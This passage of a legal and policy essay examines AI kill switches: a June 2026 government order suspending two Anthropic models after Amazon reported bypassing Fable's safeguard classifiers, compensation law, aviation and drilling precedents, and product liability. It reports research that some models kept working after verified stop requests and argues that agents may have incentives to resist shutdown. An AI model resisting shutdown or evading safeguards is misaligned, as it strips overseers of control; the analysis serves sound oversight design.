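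Airlines also know more about their aircraft than regulators do. But they have engineers who can challenge the manufacturer, they must report certain occurrences, and independent investigators examine what went wrong. AI laws rely on firms in much the same way, without most of these checks. A firm's knowledge is a good reason for authorities to ask it first, but they shouldn't simply take its word, because it earns money while the system runs.

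Governments may also leave the first decision to firms because they lack the staff and information to make it themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes technical expertise and costly institutions that governments struggle to provide. If this is why firms decide first, they should lose that role as regulators gain staff and information, whereas better-equipped regulators should make no difference if firms decide because they own the systems. California's plan to put independent verifiers inside AI laboratories and give the state a shutdown power fits the explanation that governments lack expertise.

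Federal policy is the harder case because the executive order and the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 leave almost everything to the firms. This could reflect respect for property, or equally a wish not to slow down an industry that the government wants to win. The second explanation fits the order's title, which mentions promoting innovation.

### A switch that attackers could use

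Requiring every large developer to maintain an off-switch may give criminals and hostile states a new target. A forged shutdown order could do more damage than the agent it shuts down. If 5,000 businesses each lose $1,000 an hour while a model is down, a forged order costs them $5 million an hour together.

The objection is weaker than it looks against the laws and bills described here, because none of them lets officials shut down the machines directly. The Secretary of Homeland Security would send an order to a company, and its staff would carry it out. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already refuse requests and close accounts, so an attacker who broke into its systems could do the same today. The mandate therefore adds less danger than giving officials direct control would.

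An employee who believes that hesitating will cost $20 million a day is a good target for a convincing impostor. Perez therefore argues that someone other than the agent must check who is giving a stop order and whether that person has the authority to demand that measure.

If the developer spends ten minutes verifying the request by calling the department back on a known number, the retailer's agent places another 750 false orders. That delay is worth accepting to protect thousands of other businesses. The developer should want more proof for broader measures, perhaps two officials and a confirmed call before it shuts a model down for everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve the weights also helps, because a company that falls for a forgery can start the model again.

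Controls inside the chips would be more dangerous. Some researchers propose processors that, like the agent in Holtman's design, work only while someone keeps renewing their permission, in this case the manufacturer or a regulator. This would make it harder for a firm to ignore a shutdown order, and it could stop copies that no developer controls. But anyone who blocked the renewals could halt every machine that depended on them, including those in hospitals.

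## What the state owes the owner when it orders a shutdown

In June 2026 the US government took two of the most capable AI models offline by sending their developer a letter. It used neither special chips nor a law on AI. The models were back within three weeks, but the episode left open what a government owes the people whose system it shuts down.

### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the public version, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems.

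On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials too. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

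A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it cut off access for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

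Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests for help with code more often.

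### The dispute over the danger

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable.

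Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic added that applying this standard for recalls across the industry would essentially halt new model releases. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested could do the same.

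Under the earlier test for a justified shutdown, Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns how much of the expected harm a shutdown would remove. If an attacker can get the same help from eight other models, taking Fable offline removes very little of it. The government's best reply concerns the probability and size of the harm, because someone who has got past the safeguards once may get further next time, and the model behind those safeguards was more capable than its rivals. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos set.

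The public evidence on the technique Amazon reported favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. The worry that someone will find another bypass is harder to dismiss, but it would have applied equally on the day of the release. According to a source close to the company, the government knew about the release in advance and did not oppose it.

Anthropic owned both models but did not base its objection on ownership. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", but complained that this order did not come from one. Both sides therefore based their arguments on risk, but disagreed about how much there was and who had to prove it.

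### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority for the order plausible but calls the order a "standardless export letter". Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch models on and off as national security assets.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

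The order fit export law poorly. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether access to a model counts as an export, since a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or source code. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials used the wrong legal tool for a contested safety intervention, and that the order singled out foreign nationals only because export control was the tool available. That would explain why the order did not mention Americans, even though an American criminal could exploit the flaw it addressed just as easily.

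Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. The Commerce Secretary signed the June order, though White House officials had led the talks. The order was written to shut off foreign access, but in practice it shut off two models for everyone. Nobody outside the government learned what would justify such an order, so developers could not tell whether a less serious flaw would lead to another one.

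Four members of Congress asked Lutnick more specific questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

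A power like this also affects companies that don't receive a letter. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that same month at the government's request. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest, even though the request was based only on voluntary agreements.

Without a standard, it is also hard to tell a safety order from a punishment. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. In August a judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling does not show that the June order was retaliation, but the government would have eased the suspicion much more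 by publishing a standard and applying it to every developer than by issuing a denial.

### When the state has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the firm could claim compensation for temporarily losing its customers as well as for the use of its plant.

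However, the government often owes nothing when it stops a harmful use of property. The best-known example is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Cedar rust is a fungus that alternates between red cedars, which it barely harms, and apple trees, whose leaves and fruit it ruins. Virginia let its state entomologist order owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. Miller had to cut down a large number of ornamental trees. He received $100 for the cost of the work and could keep the wood, but he got nothing for the value of the standing trees or the fall in the value of his land.

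The Supreme Court upheld this unanimously, without deciding whether the cedars were a nuisance in the traditional sense. The Court reasoned that Virginia could not save both the cedars and the apples, and that it was entitled to save whichever was worth more to the public.

The distinction does not depend on harm alone, though. In 1942 the government closed the country's non-essential gold mines so that the miners would dig for metals needed in the war. The mines were harming nobody, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, mainly because the government had never taken possession of them. When the state restricts the use of property without taking it, American courts generally weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. Owners find it particularly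 hard to get compensation for temporary restrictions. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as automatically being a taking.

### Infected cedars or a requisitioned laundry

Under these precedents, Anthropic probably had no good claim to compensation. Commerce did not run the models itself, and it said it was protecting other people. Anthropic kept the weights, much as Miller kept his wood, and could sell access to the models again after eighteen days.

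The comparison with the cedars holds only if the danger is real. Nobody seriously disputed that the fungus spread from cedars to apple trees, but Anthropic disputed almost everything about the danger from Fable. If officials stop a harmless model out of caution, its owner bears a loss to reassure everyone else. The Supreme Court wrote in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the Fifth Amendment is meant to stop the government "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens", and a mistaken shutdown fits that description fairly well.

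A shutdown would look more like the laundry if an agency ordered a model off the market and kept running it for its own purposes. The conditions for restarting could also make a shutdown resemble a requisition. When Fable returned, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Anthropic presents these commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals, so they may well have been voluntary. If an agency demanded them, the demands could be judged by the test the Supreme Court applies to conditions on building permits, which must be connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportional to it. A demand that Anthropic block Amazon's bypass technique would easily pass that test. Free computing power for the government's research would be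 much harder to connect to that one bypass.

Legislators can also compensate owners where the Constitution does not require it. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry that it destroys to contain avian flu, but not for the months when the barns stand empty. It pays because farmers who expected nothing would have a reason to hide sick birds. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its own model would likewise have a reason to keep quiet if it expected no compensation for a shutdown.

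The state should compensate owners for some shutdowns but not all. Suppose an order costs a developer and its customers $200 million and averts $50 million of expected harm. Officials might issue the order anyway if the state didn't have to pay, since the public would blame them for an attack but hardly notice the lost sales. If the state always paid, officials would count the cost, but developers could release dangerous models knowing that taxpayers would cover the recall. A sensible compromise is for the state to pay unless it can show afterwards that the evidence it had at the time justified the order. This would be hard on some owners of harmless models, who would go unpaid after a reasonable mistake, but it would discourage orders based on a hunch.

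### Grounded aircraft and idle drilling rigs

Two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model, citing evidence of similarities between the two flights. Federal law lets the agency act without notice in an emergency but requires it to open a proceeding immediately.

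The grounding lasted twenty months. Boeing rewrote the software that had forced the aircraft's noses down, and the agency published the proposed repairs for public comment before approving them. Airlines then had to install the software, move some wiring, retrain their pilots and fly each aircraft without passengers before putting it back into service. The government paid nobody for the lost flights. Boeing set aside more than $8 billion to compensate the airlines, so the company whose design had caused the danger bore most of the cost.

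In May 2010, weeks after the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded and killed eleven workers, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months to check whether other rigs were safe. The order stopped work on 33 wells. In June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium because the department had not explained why rigs with no known fault should stop as well. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. In July the department issued a second moratorium, which it explained at greater length and defined by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth. It lifted that moratorium in October, some weeks early.

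The second moratorium stopped largely the same rigs as the first, but because of the injunction, the department had to give reasons that engineers and judges could check. An agency that has written down its reasons for a shutdown will find it harder to keep the shutdown in place once those reasons no longer hold.

Feldman objected that the drilling order covered too much. The June order may have covered too little, because it applied to only one company, and Anthropic said its competitors' models could do the same things. The 737 order fits the danger better than either, because it grounded every aircraft with the suspect design, whichever airline owned it, and left other aircraft flying.

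Copying the aviation case completely would be a mistake. The agency had two wrecks to examine, and a government that waited for similar evidence about an AI model might not act until the harm was done. The rule about restarting is easier to apply to AI. Once officials have identified a fault, the developer can know what it must repair and how to prove the repair.

### Safeguards and where they conflict

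If shutdown authority rests on ownership, a state order is an exception to the owner's control, so its safeguards are meant to keep the exception short and compensate the owner for the loss. Safeguards must keep the order accurate if the authority rests on reducing risk.

| Safeguard | Ownership ground | Risk ground | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the stop, with time to object | As much as the danger allows | Hours of talks, then immediate effect |
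| Evidence | Shown to the owner, who may contest it | Good enough to estimate the harm and the cost of stopping | Only verbal at first, according to Anthropic |
| Expiry | A fixed date, when control returns to the owner | When the danger ends | "Until further notice" |
| Review | A court, if the owner asks | Technical experts, whoever asks | No review by other departments |
| Restart | Automatic unless the state proves its case again | On proof of repair | Settled in negotiations |
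| Payment | For the owner's losses | None if the danger was real | None under export-control law |

Ownership and risk reduction are both reasons to show the developer the evidence. An owner cannot contest a fault that nobody has described to them, and an engineer cannot repair it. Publishing a bypass might help attackers, but that is no reason to keep it from the company that has to fix it. The need for evidence also makes Sacks's account and Anthropic's easier to reconcile. The government may sincerely have offered Anthropic a chance to repair the model, but the company could do little with the offer if it did not know what to repair.

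Ownership and risk reduction conflict over notice, because an owner who gets a hearing before the stop may keep a dangerous model running until the hearing ends. American mining law has a workable answer. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger at a surface mine can stop work on the spot. The operator can then ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days, and the order lapses after thirty days unless officials hold a public hearing. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1981, reasoning that a prompt hearing afterwards can be enough when the danger is urgent. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have had a decision by about 17 June.

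Expiry and proof of repair also work against each other, but an order can use them in sequence. Officials can first impose a short stop on suspicion, which lapses unless they establish a fault at the hearing. If they do, a second stop lasts until there is proof of repair.

Court review is the weakest safeguard in current export law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but it is much harder to argue that the evidence was weak, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

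### The customers

Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, was an Anthropic customer. It makes drafting and case-management software for American lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That was probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Legion dropped the case once access returned.

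Ownership offers customers like Legion very little. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the year, and a firm named Omnia lost a contract to buy plate from the company at a good price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. A customer that gets no payment when the state seizes the goods for its own use can hardly expect any when the state shuts down a model to prevent harm.

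Justifying a shutdown by risk reduction doesn't entitle customers to payment either, but it does require officials to weigh customers' losses before signing the order. Some of the losses in June also reduced safety. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, and the think tank CEPA points out that a measure against cyberattacks hurt the people defending against them. If officials had weighed these losses, they might have let a list of trusted organisations keep their access from the start, rather than two weeks later. Customers can also supply evidence that the developer lacks. The court heard the challenge to the drilling moratorium even though the lead plaintiff, Hornbeck Offshore, owned service vessels rather than rigs.

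Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent had been running on Fable that Friday, with the pharmacies' insulin among its orders. Neither the retailer nor the pharmacies had caused the danger, and neither received a letter. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for losing a model. The retailer's plan could be modest, with an older model already tested on the insulin orders and an employee who knows how to place them by hand until that model is running.

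## How product liability law treats the power to shut down

If the retailer has no such plan and a pharmacy patient goes without insulin, she may sue the companies that made and ran the agent. Product liability law determines whether a company must pay for injuries its product causes. A company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to build an off-switch, check that it works and use it, although product liability law gives nobody the authority to shut an agent down. Liability is also the usual remedy when an owner stands to lose less from a dangerous agent than everyone else does.

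### Negligence, strict liability and defects

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this harms someone. The injured person has to show what the company should have done differently. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains how American law came to have both negligence and strict liability for products. In the nineteenth century, people could generally sue a seller only if they had a contract with it. In the early twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* allowed drivers, and even pedestrians, to sue a car's manufacturer for negligence. Courts added strict liability in the middle of the century, when mass production had made it very hard for customers to find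 out what had gone wrong inside a factory.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its blueprint, such as when one bottle out of thousands has a hairline crack. It has a design defect when the blueprint itself is flawed. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a danger that was not obvious. A missing off-switch would be a design defect, if it is a defect at all, because every copy of the agent would lack one.

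Courts at first judged designs by what an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now use some form of risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In 1998 the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* required the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risks. Sharkey notes that this stricter rule has not spread widely, but a claimant who can describe a safer design has a much easier case under any version of the test.

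Under the risk-utility test, strict liability for designs closely resembles negligence, since both compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. But strict liability concerns the product rather than what the company did, so a developer that had good reason to think its off-switch worked may have been careful and still have sold a defective agent.

American claimants face two obstacles before they reach any of these tests. First, courts have traditionally thought of products as physical things, distinct from services, and a model that a developer runs on its own machines looks rather like a service. Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product anyway because of the scale of harm it can do. Second, courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses from the maker of a defective product. The supplier lost only money on Friday night, so it has a weaker claim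 than the patient left without insulin.

### What a working off-switch is worth

Suppose a developer sells a purchasing agent to 1,000 pharmacies, and each deployment has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 million of injuries. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $1 million. A stop function that averts 60% of this would prevent $600,000 of expected harm to patients. If it costs $200,000, including the business that pharmacies lose when somebody stops an agent by mistake, a jury would have good reason to call a design without it defective.

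The stop function is worth its cost if it averts more than 20% of the harm. Suppose someone notices the fault in time in 80% of cases, and stopping the agent at that point prevents three-quarters of the harm. The stop function then averts 60% of the harm, but only if the agent always stops when told.

| How often the agent obeys | Harm averted | Net benefit of the stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $600,000 | $400,000 |
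| 2 times in 3 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 time in 3 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| 1 time in 6 | $100,000 | A loss of $100,000 |

A developer could cite this table in its defence, arguing that a stop function was not worth fitting because its agent would have ignored it. The arithmetic is correct, but the developer would be admitting to a worse fault, and the claimant can reply that the developer should have sold an agent that obeys. If training the agent to stop reliably costs another $150,000, the training and the stop function together cost $350,000 and avert $600,000 of harm, so the combination passes the test even though the stop function alone may fail it.

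Monitoring matters as much as obedience. If nobody watches the agents at night and people notice only one fault in five in time, the stop function prevents only 15% of the harm even when the agents always obey it, and it costs more than the harm it prevents.

### The boat without a kill switch

An American court considered a missing off-switch in a case about a boating accident. In May 1973, Samuel Bailey's bass boat hit a partly submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, and the boat circled back and killed him with its propeller. His widow and children sued the dealer, Boatland of Houston, arguing among other things that the motor should have cut out when he fell.

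The family pointed to a simple device called the "Quick Kill", designed by George Horton. A cord ties the driver to the ignition key, so the motor shuts off if the driver falls out. Horton applied for a patent in January 1973, two months before Boatland sold the boat, but kept the idea to himself until he obtained the patent in 1974. Racing boats had used homemade versions for thirty years. By the time of the trial, Boatland was fitting kill switches to the boats it sold.

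The jury found that Bailey's boat was not defective, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Justice McGee (1980) wrote in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* that the feasibility of a safer design is "a relative, not an absolute, concept". The more practical and affordable the alternative was when the company made the product, the more readily a jury may find the product defective. The claimant's best evidence is that somebody was already using the safer design, but evidence that somebody could have developed it also counts. The dealer could show that nobody was selling kill switches for bass boats in March 1973.

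McGee distinguished the state of the art, which was what was scientifically and economically practical at the time, from custom, which was what the industry usually did. Two dissenting judges thought the majority had confused the two. The idea of cutting off a motor was inexpensive and seventy years old, and the boat's manufacturer, Willis Hudson, testified that he could have made a switch himself but had not thought of it. The dissent is persuasive that Hudson did not have to wait for Horton's patent, but it is less persuasive about the verdict, because the majority held only that the jury could hear the dealer's evidence. A different jury could have found for the family on the same facts.

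Hudson still doubted that people would use kill switches, much as a developer might doubt that a busy retailer will watch its agent. Congress has since required people driving most motorboats under 26 feet long to attach the switch when travelling at speed, under a law that took effect in April 2021.

### Whether resisting shutdown is a defect

A boat's motor cannot interfere with its kill switch, but an AI agent might keep working after a genuine order to stop, or hide the fault that would have prompted the order. Ordinary buyers surely expect software to stop when they tell it to, so an agent that resists would probably fail the older consumer-expectations test. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant would have a stronger case if they described a better design.

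The most practical alternative is a cut-off outside the agent. The program that carries out the model's requests could stop doing so once an authorised person gives the order, whatever the model produces next. The developer could also add the step limit that Zittrain proposes or the continuing permission that Holtman describes. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, and developers already close customers' accounts every day. In *Boatland*'s terms, the claimant could show that the design was possible and that companies were using something like it.

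A more ambitious alternative is a model trained differently. Biyani and colleagues found that some models kept working after verifying a stop request. If a claimant could show that a rival model did the same tasks equally well and stopped reliably, the developer would struggle to call the safer design impractical. Otherwise, the developer could reasonably argue that useful agents tend to have a reason to interfere with shutdown, as Thornley's theorems suggest, and that nobody yet knows how to remove that reason through training without making the agent useless.

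That reply answers a claim that the developer should have trained a better model, but it does not excuse leaving out the external cut-off. If anything, it strengthens a claim over the missing cut-off, because a manufacturer that knows it cannot remove a danger has more reason to guard against it.

The claimant must also prove that the agent's resistance to shutdown caused her injury. Nobody could say whether the propeller struck Bailey as he fell or when the boat came back, and a kill switch might have saved him only in the second case. Likewise, if an agent did all its damage before anyone tried to stop it, its resistance caused none of that damage. The claimant would need logs showing when somebody gave the shutdown order and what the agent did afterwards.

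An agent that shuts down for any stranger who asks, or drops a pharmacy's insulin orders halfway through, may be defective too.

### The European Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces Europe's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products marketed that day under neither set of rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. An agent already on the market stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it.

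The Directive defines software as a product, which had been disputed. It covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. The main exception is free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. The recitals, which introduce and explain the EU Directive, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that results. So a developer could not escape liability simply by saying that nobody had told its agent to resist shutdown. It could still argue that the best scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, though member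 states may remove that defence in some circumstances.

The Directive also helps claimants who cannot explain how a model works. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. An AI agent's failure to stop when ordered might well qualify. The court must also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk system without a working stop button could trigger this second presumption. The developer may rebut either presumption.

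Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. The supplier would get nothing for its lost sales. The victim of Zittrain's "curse" might do better, because medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury. She would still have to show that the agent was defective, and it may not be if it torments her exactly as its buyer intended. Her best argument might be that a safe agent would not have run for ten years without anyone renewing its permission.

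A contract cannot take these rights away from an injured person, and someone else's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. If a defect in the model injures a patient and the retailer missed the supplier's calls, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of the money from any other company that is liable.

### Whether keeping a switch makes a developer pay more

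Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. For example, a toaster's maker is not normally liable for a fault that a later owner causes by changing the wiring. But a manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a lack of safety updates, within the "manufacturer's control". That control continues after the sale if the manufacturer supplies or authorises the product's components, or can supply updates.

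The definition does not mention off-switches, but a developer that can shut down its customers' copies remotely can usually update them too, and may then be liable for faults that arise years later. A developer that keeps control and relies on the defence based on scientific knowledge may also have to account for discoveries made after the sale. The worry is that developers will cut this remote connection to reduce their liability.

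The 1,000 pharmacies provide a test of this worry if they run the agent on their own servers. If the developer keeps the connection, it pays $200,000 for the stop function and is liable for the remaining $400,000 of expected harm, for a total of $600,000. If it cuts the connection, it saves the $200,000 and is liable only for defects that existed at the time of sale.

| Share of expected harm from defects present at the sale | Cost to the developer if it keeps the connection | Cost if it cuts the connection |
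|---|---|---|
| 80% | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 40% | $600,000 | $400,000 |

In the last row, the developer saves $200,000 by cutting the connection, and patients suffer $600,000 more harm. So the Directive can discourage a developer from keeping a useful switch.

This should not happen often with AI agents. Most faults in a trained model are probably there from the start, even if nobody notices them for months, so the first row is more realistic than the last. A developer that runs the model on its own machines would have to close the business to give up control. One that removes the off switch but keeps sending updates stays liable. A court may also decide that an agent nobody can stop was defective when it was sold, which would make the developer liable again.

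The danger is greatest for software that a company can sell once and abandon, because the Directive creates no duty to provide updates. Lawmakers could remove much of the temptation by stating that a connection used only for emergency stops does not count as control. A developer would then be liable if its stop function failed, but having that function would not make the developer liable for every later fault in the product.

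Developers may also fear that using the switch will be taken as an admission that their product was defective. Under the Directive, a court may consider a recall or similar safety measure when deciding whether a product was defective, but according to the recitals, the measure should not create a presumption of a defect. This compromise is sensible because companies would wait too long to order a shutdown if every shutdown counted as proof of a defect.

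### American duties after the sale

American law reaches a similar result through a duty to warn after the sale. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller may have this duty if it knows, or should know, that its product poses a substantial risk of harm. The duty arises only where a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on whether the seller can find the people at risk and get the warning to them. This is easier for an AI developer, which can see what accounts are using its model, than for a company that sold lawnmowers for cash twenty years ago and may not know who owns them now.

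Sharkey applies this to faults that appear only when someone combines two products. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a manufacturer sold bare metal turbines, and parts made by other companies exposed workers to asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn. Likewise, a developer might have to warn customers if it learns that its model misbehaves when they connect it to a common ordering program, even though the developer did not write that program.

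A warning leaves the decision with the retailer operating the agent, so it doesn't help if the retailer is asleep. The law on recalls is weaker than the law on warnings. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. No American AI law provides for such an order, so a developer that knows its agent is dangerous may be able to avoid liability by emailing a warning and leaving the agent running. But if it shuts the agent down carelessly and the pharmacies run out of insulin, it may be liable.

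The law has good reason not to require recalls lightly. Tracing and repairing 100,000 cars can be very expensive, and juries would be tempted to demand a recall whenever a newer model was safer. Suspending a hosted agent, by contrast, can take only a few minutes. For a developer that can already suspend its agent, a duty to do so when the agent threatens serious injury would cost far less than a car recall, provided that somebody takes over the agent's urgent work.

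### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for American states. According to the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), developers are exploiting courts' uncertainty about whether AI models are products. The bill would classify AI models as products under existing state law. It covers only general-purpose models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled.

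The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Contracts that shift the developer's liability to smaller businesses would be void, so the retailer could not sign away its protection. An injured person could claim against the developer, distributor and operator together, and each would bear a share proportionate to its contribution to the harm.

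The bill's most useful provision for shutdown lists "human control mechanisms" among the factors a court would consider in deciding whether a model is defective. A claimant would no longer have to persuade a judge that an off-switch is the kind of feature a design needs. The list does not specify how good the switch must be, so the evidence about feasibility and obedience would still matter.

The Institute justifies the bill by saying that developers have exclusive control over a model's design, training, testing and safety mechanisms. This is largely true of the model, but the retailer controls other parts of the agent. If a fault in the retailer's data duplicates every order, the developer may have done nothing wrong. The rule on shares can deal with this if courts consider who could have prevented the particular harm instead of assuming it was always the developer.

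### Negligence as the main rule

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes relying mainly on negligence rather than product liability. A general duty to take care suits AI models better than rules written for consumer goods, because the same model can write software, answer customers and run a shop. Product liability law may also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, releases openly or provides privately.

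A second argument is that developers aren't paid for all the benefits their models provide. Suppose a model brings its developer $500,000 in profit and other people $10 million in benefits, but causes $1 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it loses $500,000 and withdraws the model, so other people lose $10 million in benefits to avoid $1 million of harm. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it was careful. This is a strong argument against making developers pay for all harm, but it has less force against the risk-utility test, which already weighs a product's benefits.

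Negligence is a weak basis for a claim because the claimant has to find out what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly defies legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could put her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. An agent that carries on after its operator tells it to stop seems to be a very clear example.

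Ramakrishnan would also let people recover financial losses when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. This might finally help the supplier, because a person who deliberately sent nine thousand false orders would be committing fraud. But a court could decide that an agent acting on bad data is more like a clerk who made a mistake.

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether liability helps reveal risks. Sharkey expects lawsuits to expose hidden dangers and give companies a reason to keep testing, as they have with medicines. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of a lawsuit to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If a developer tests its agent and finds that it ignores one stop order in ten, a future claimant could use that result as strong evidence. Without such a test, the claimant must show that a reasonable developer would have run one.

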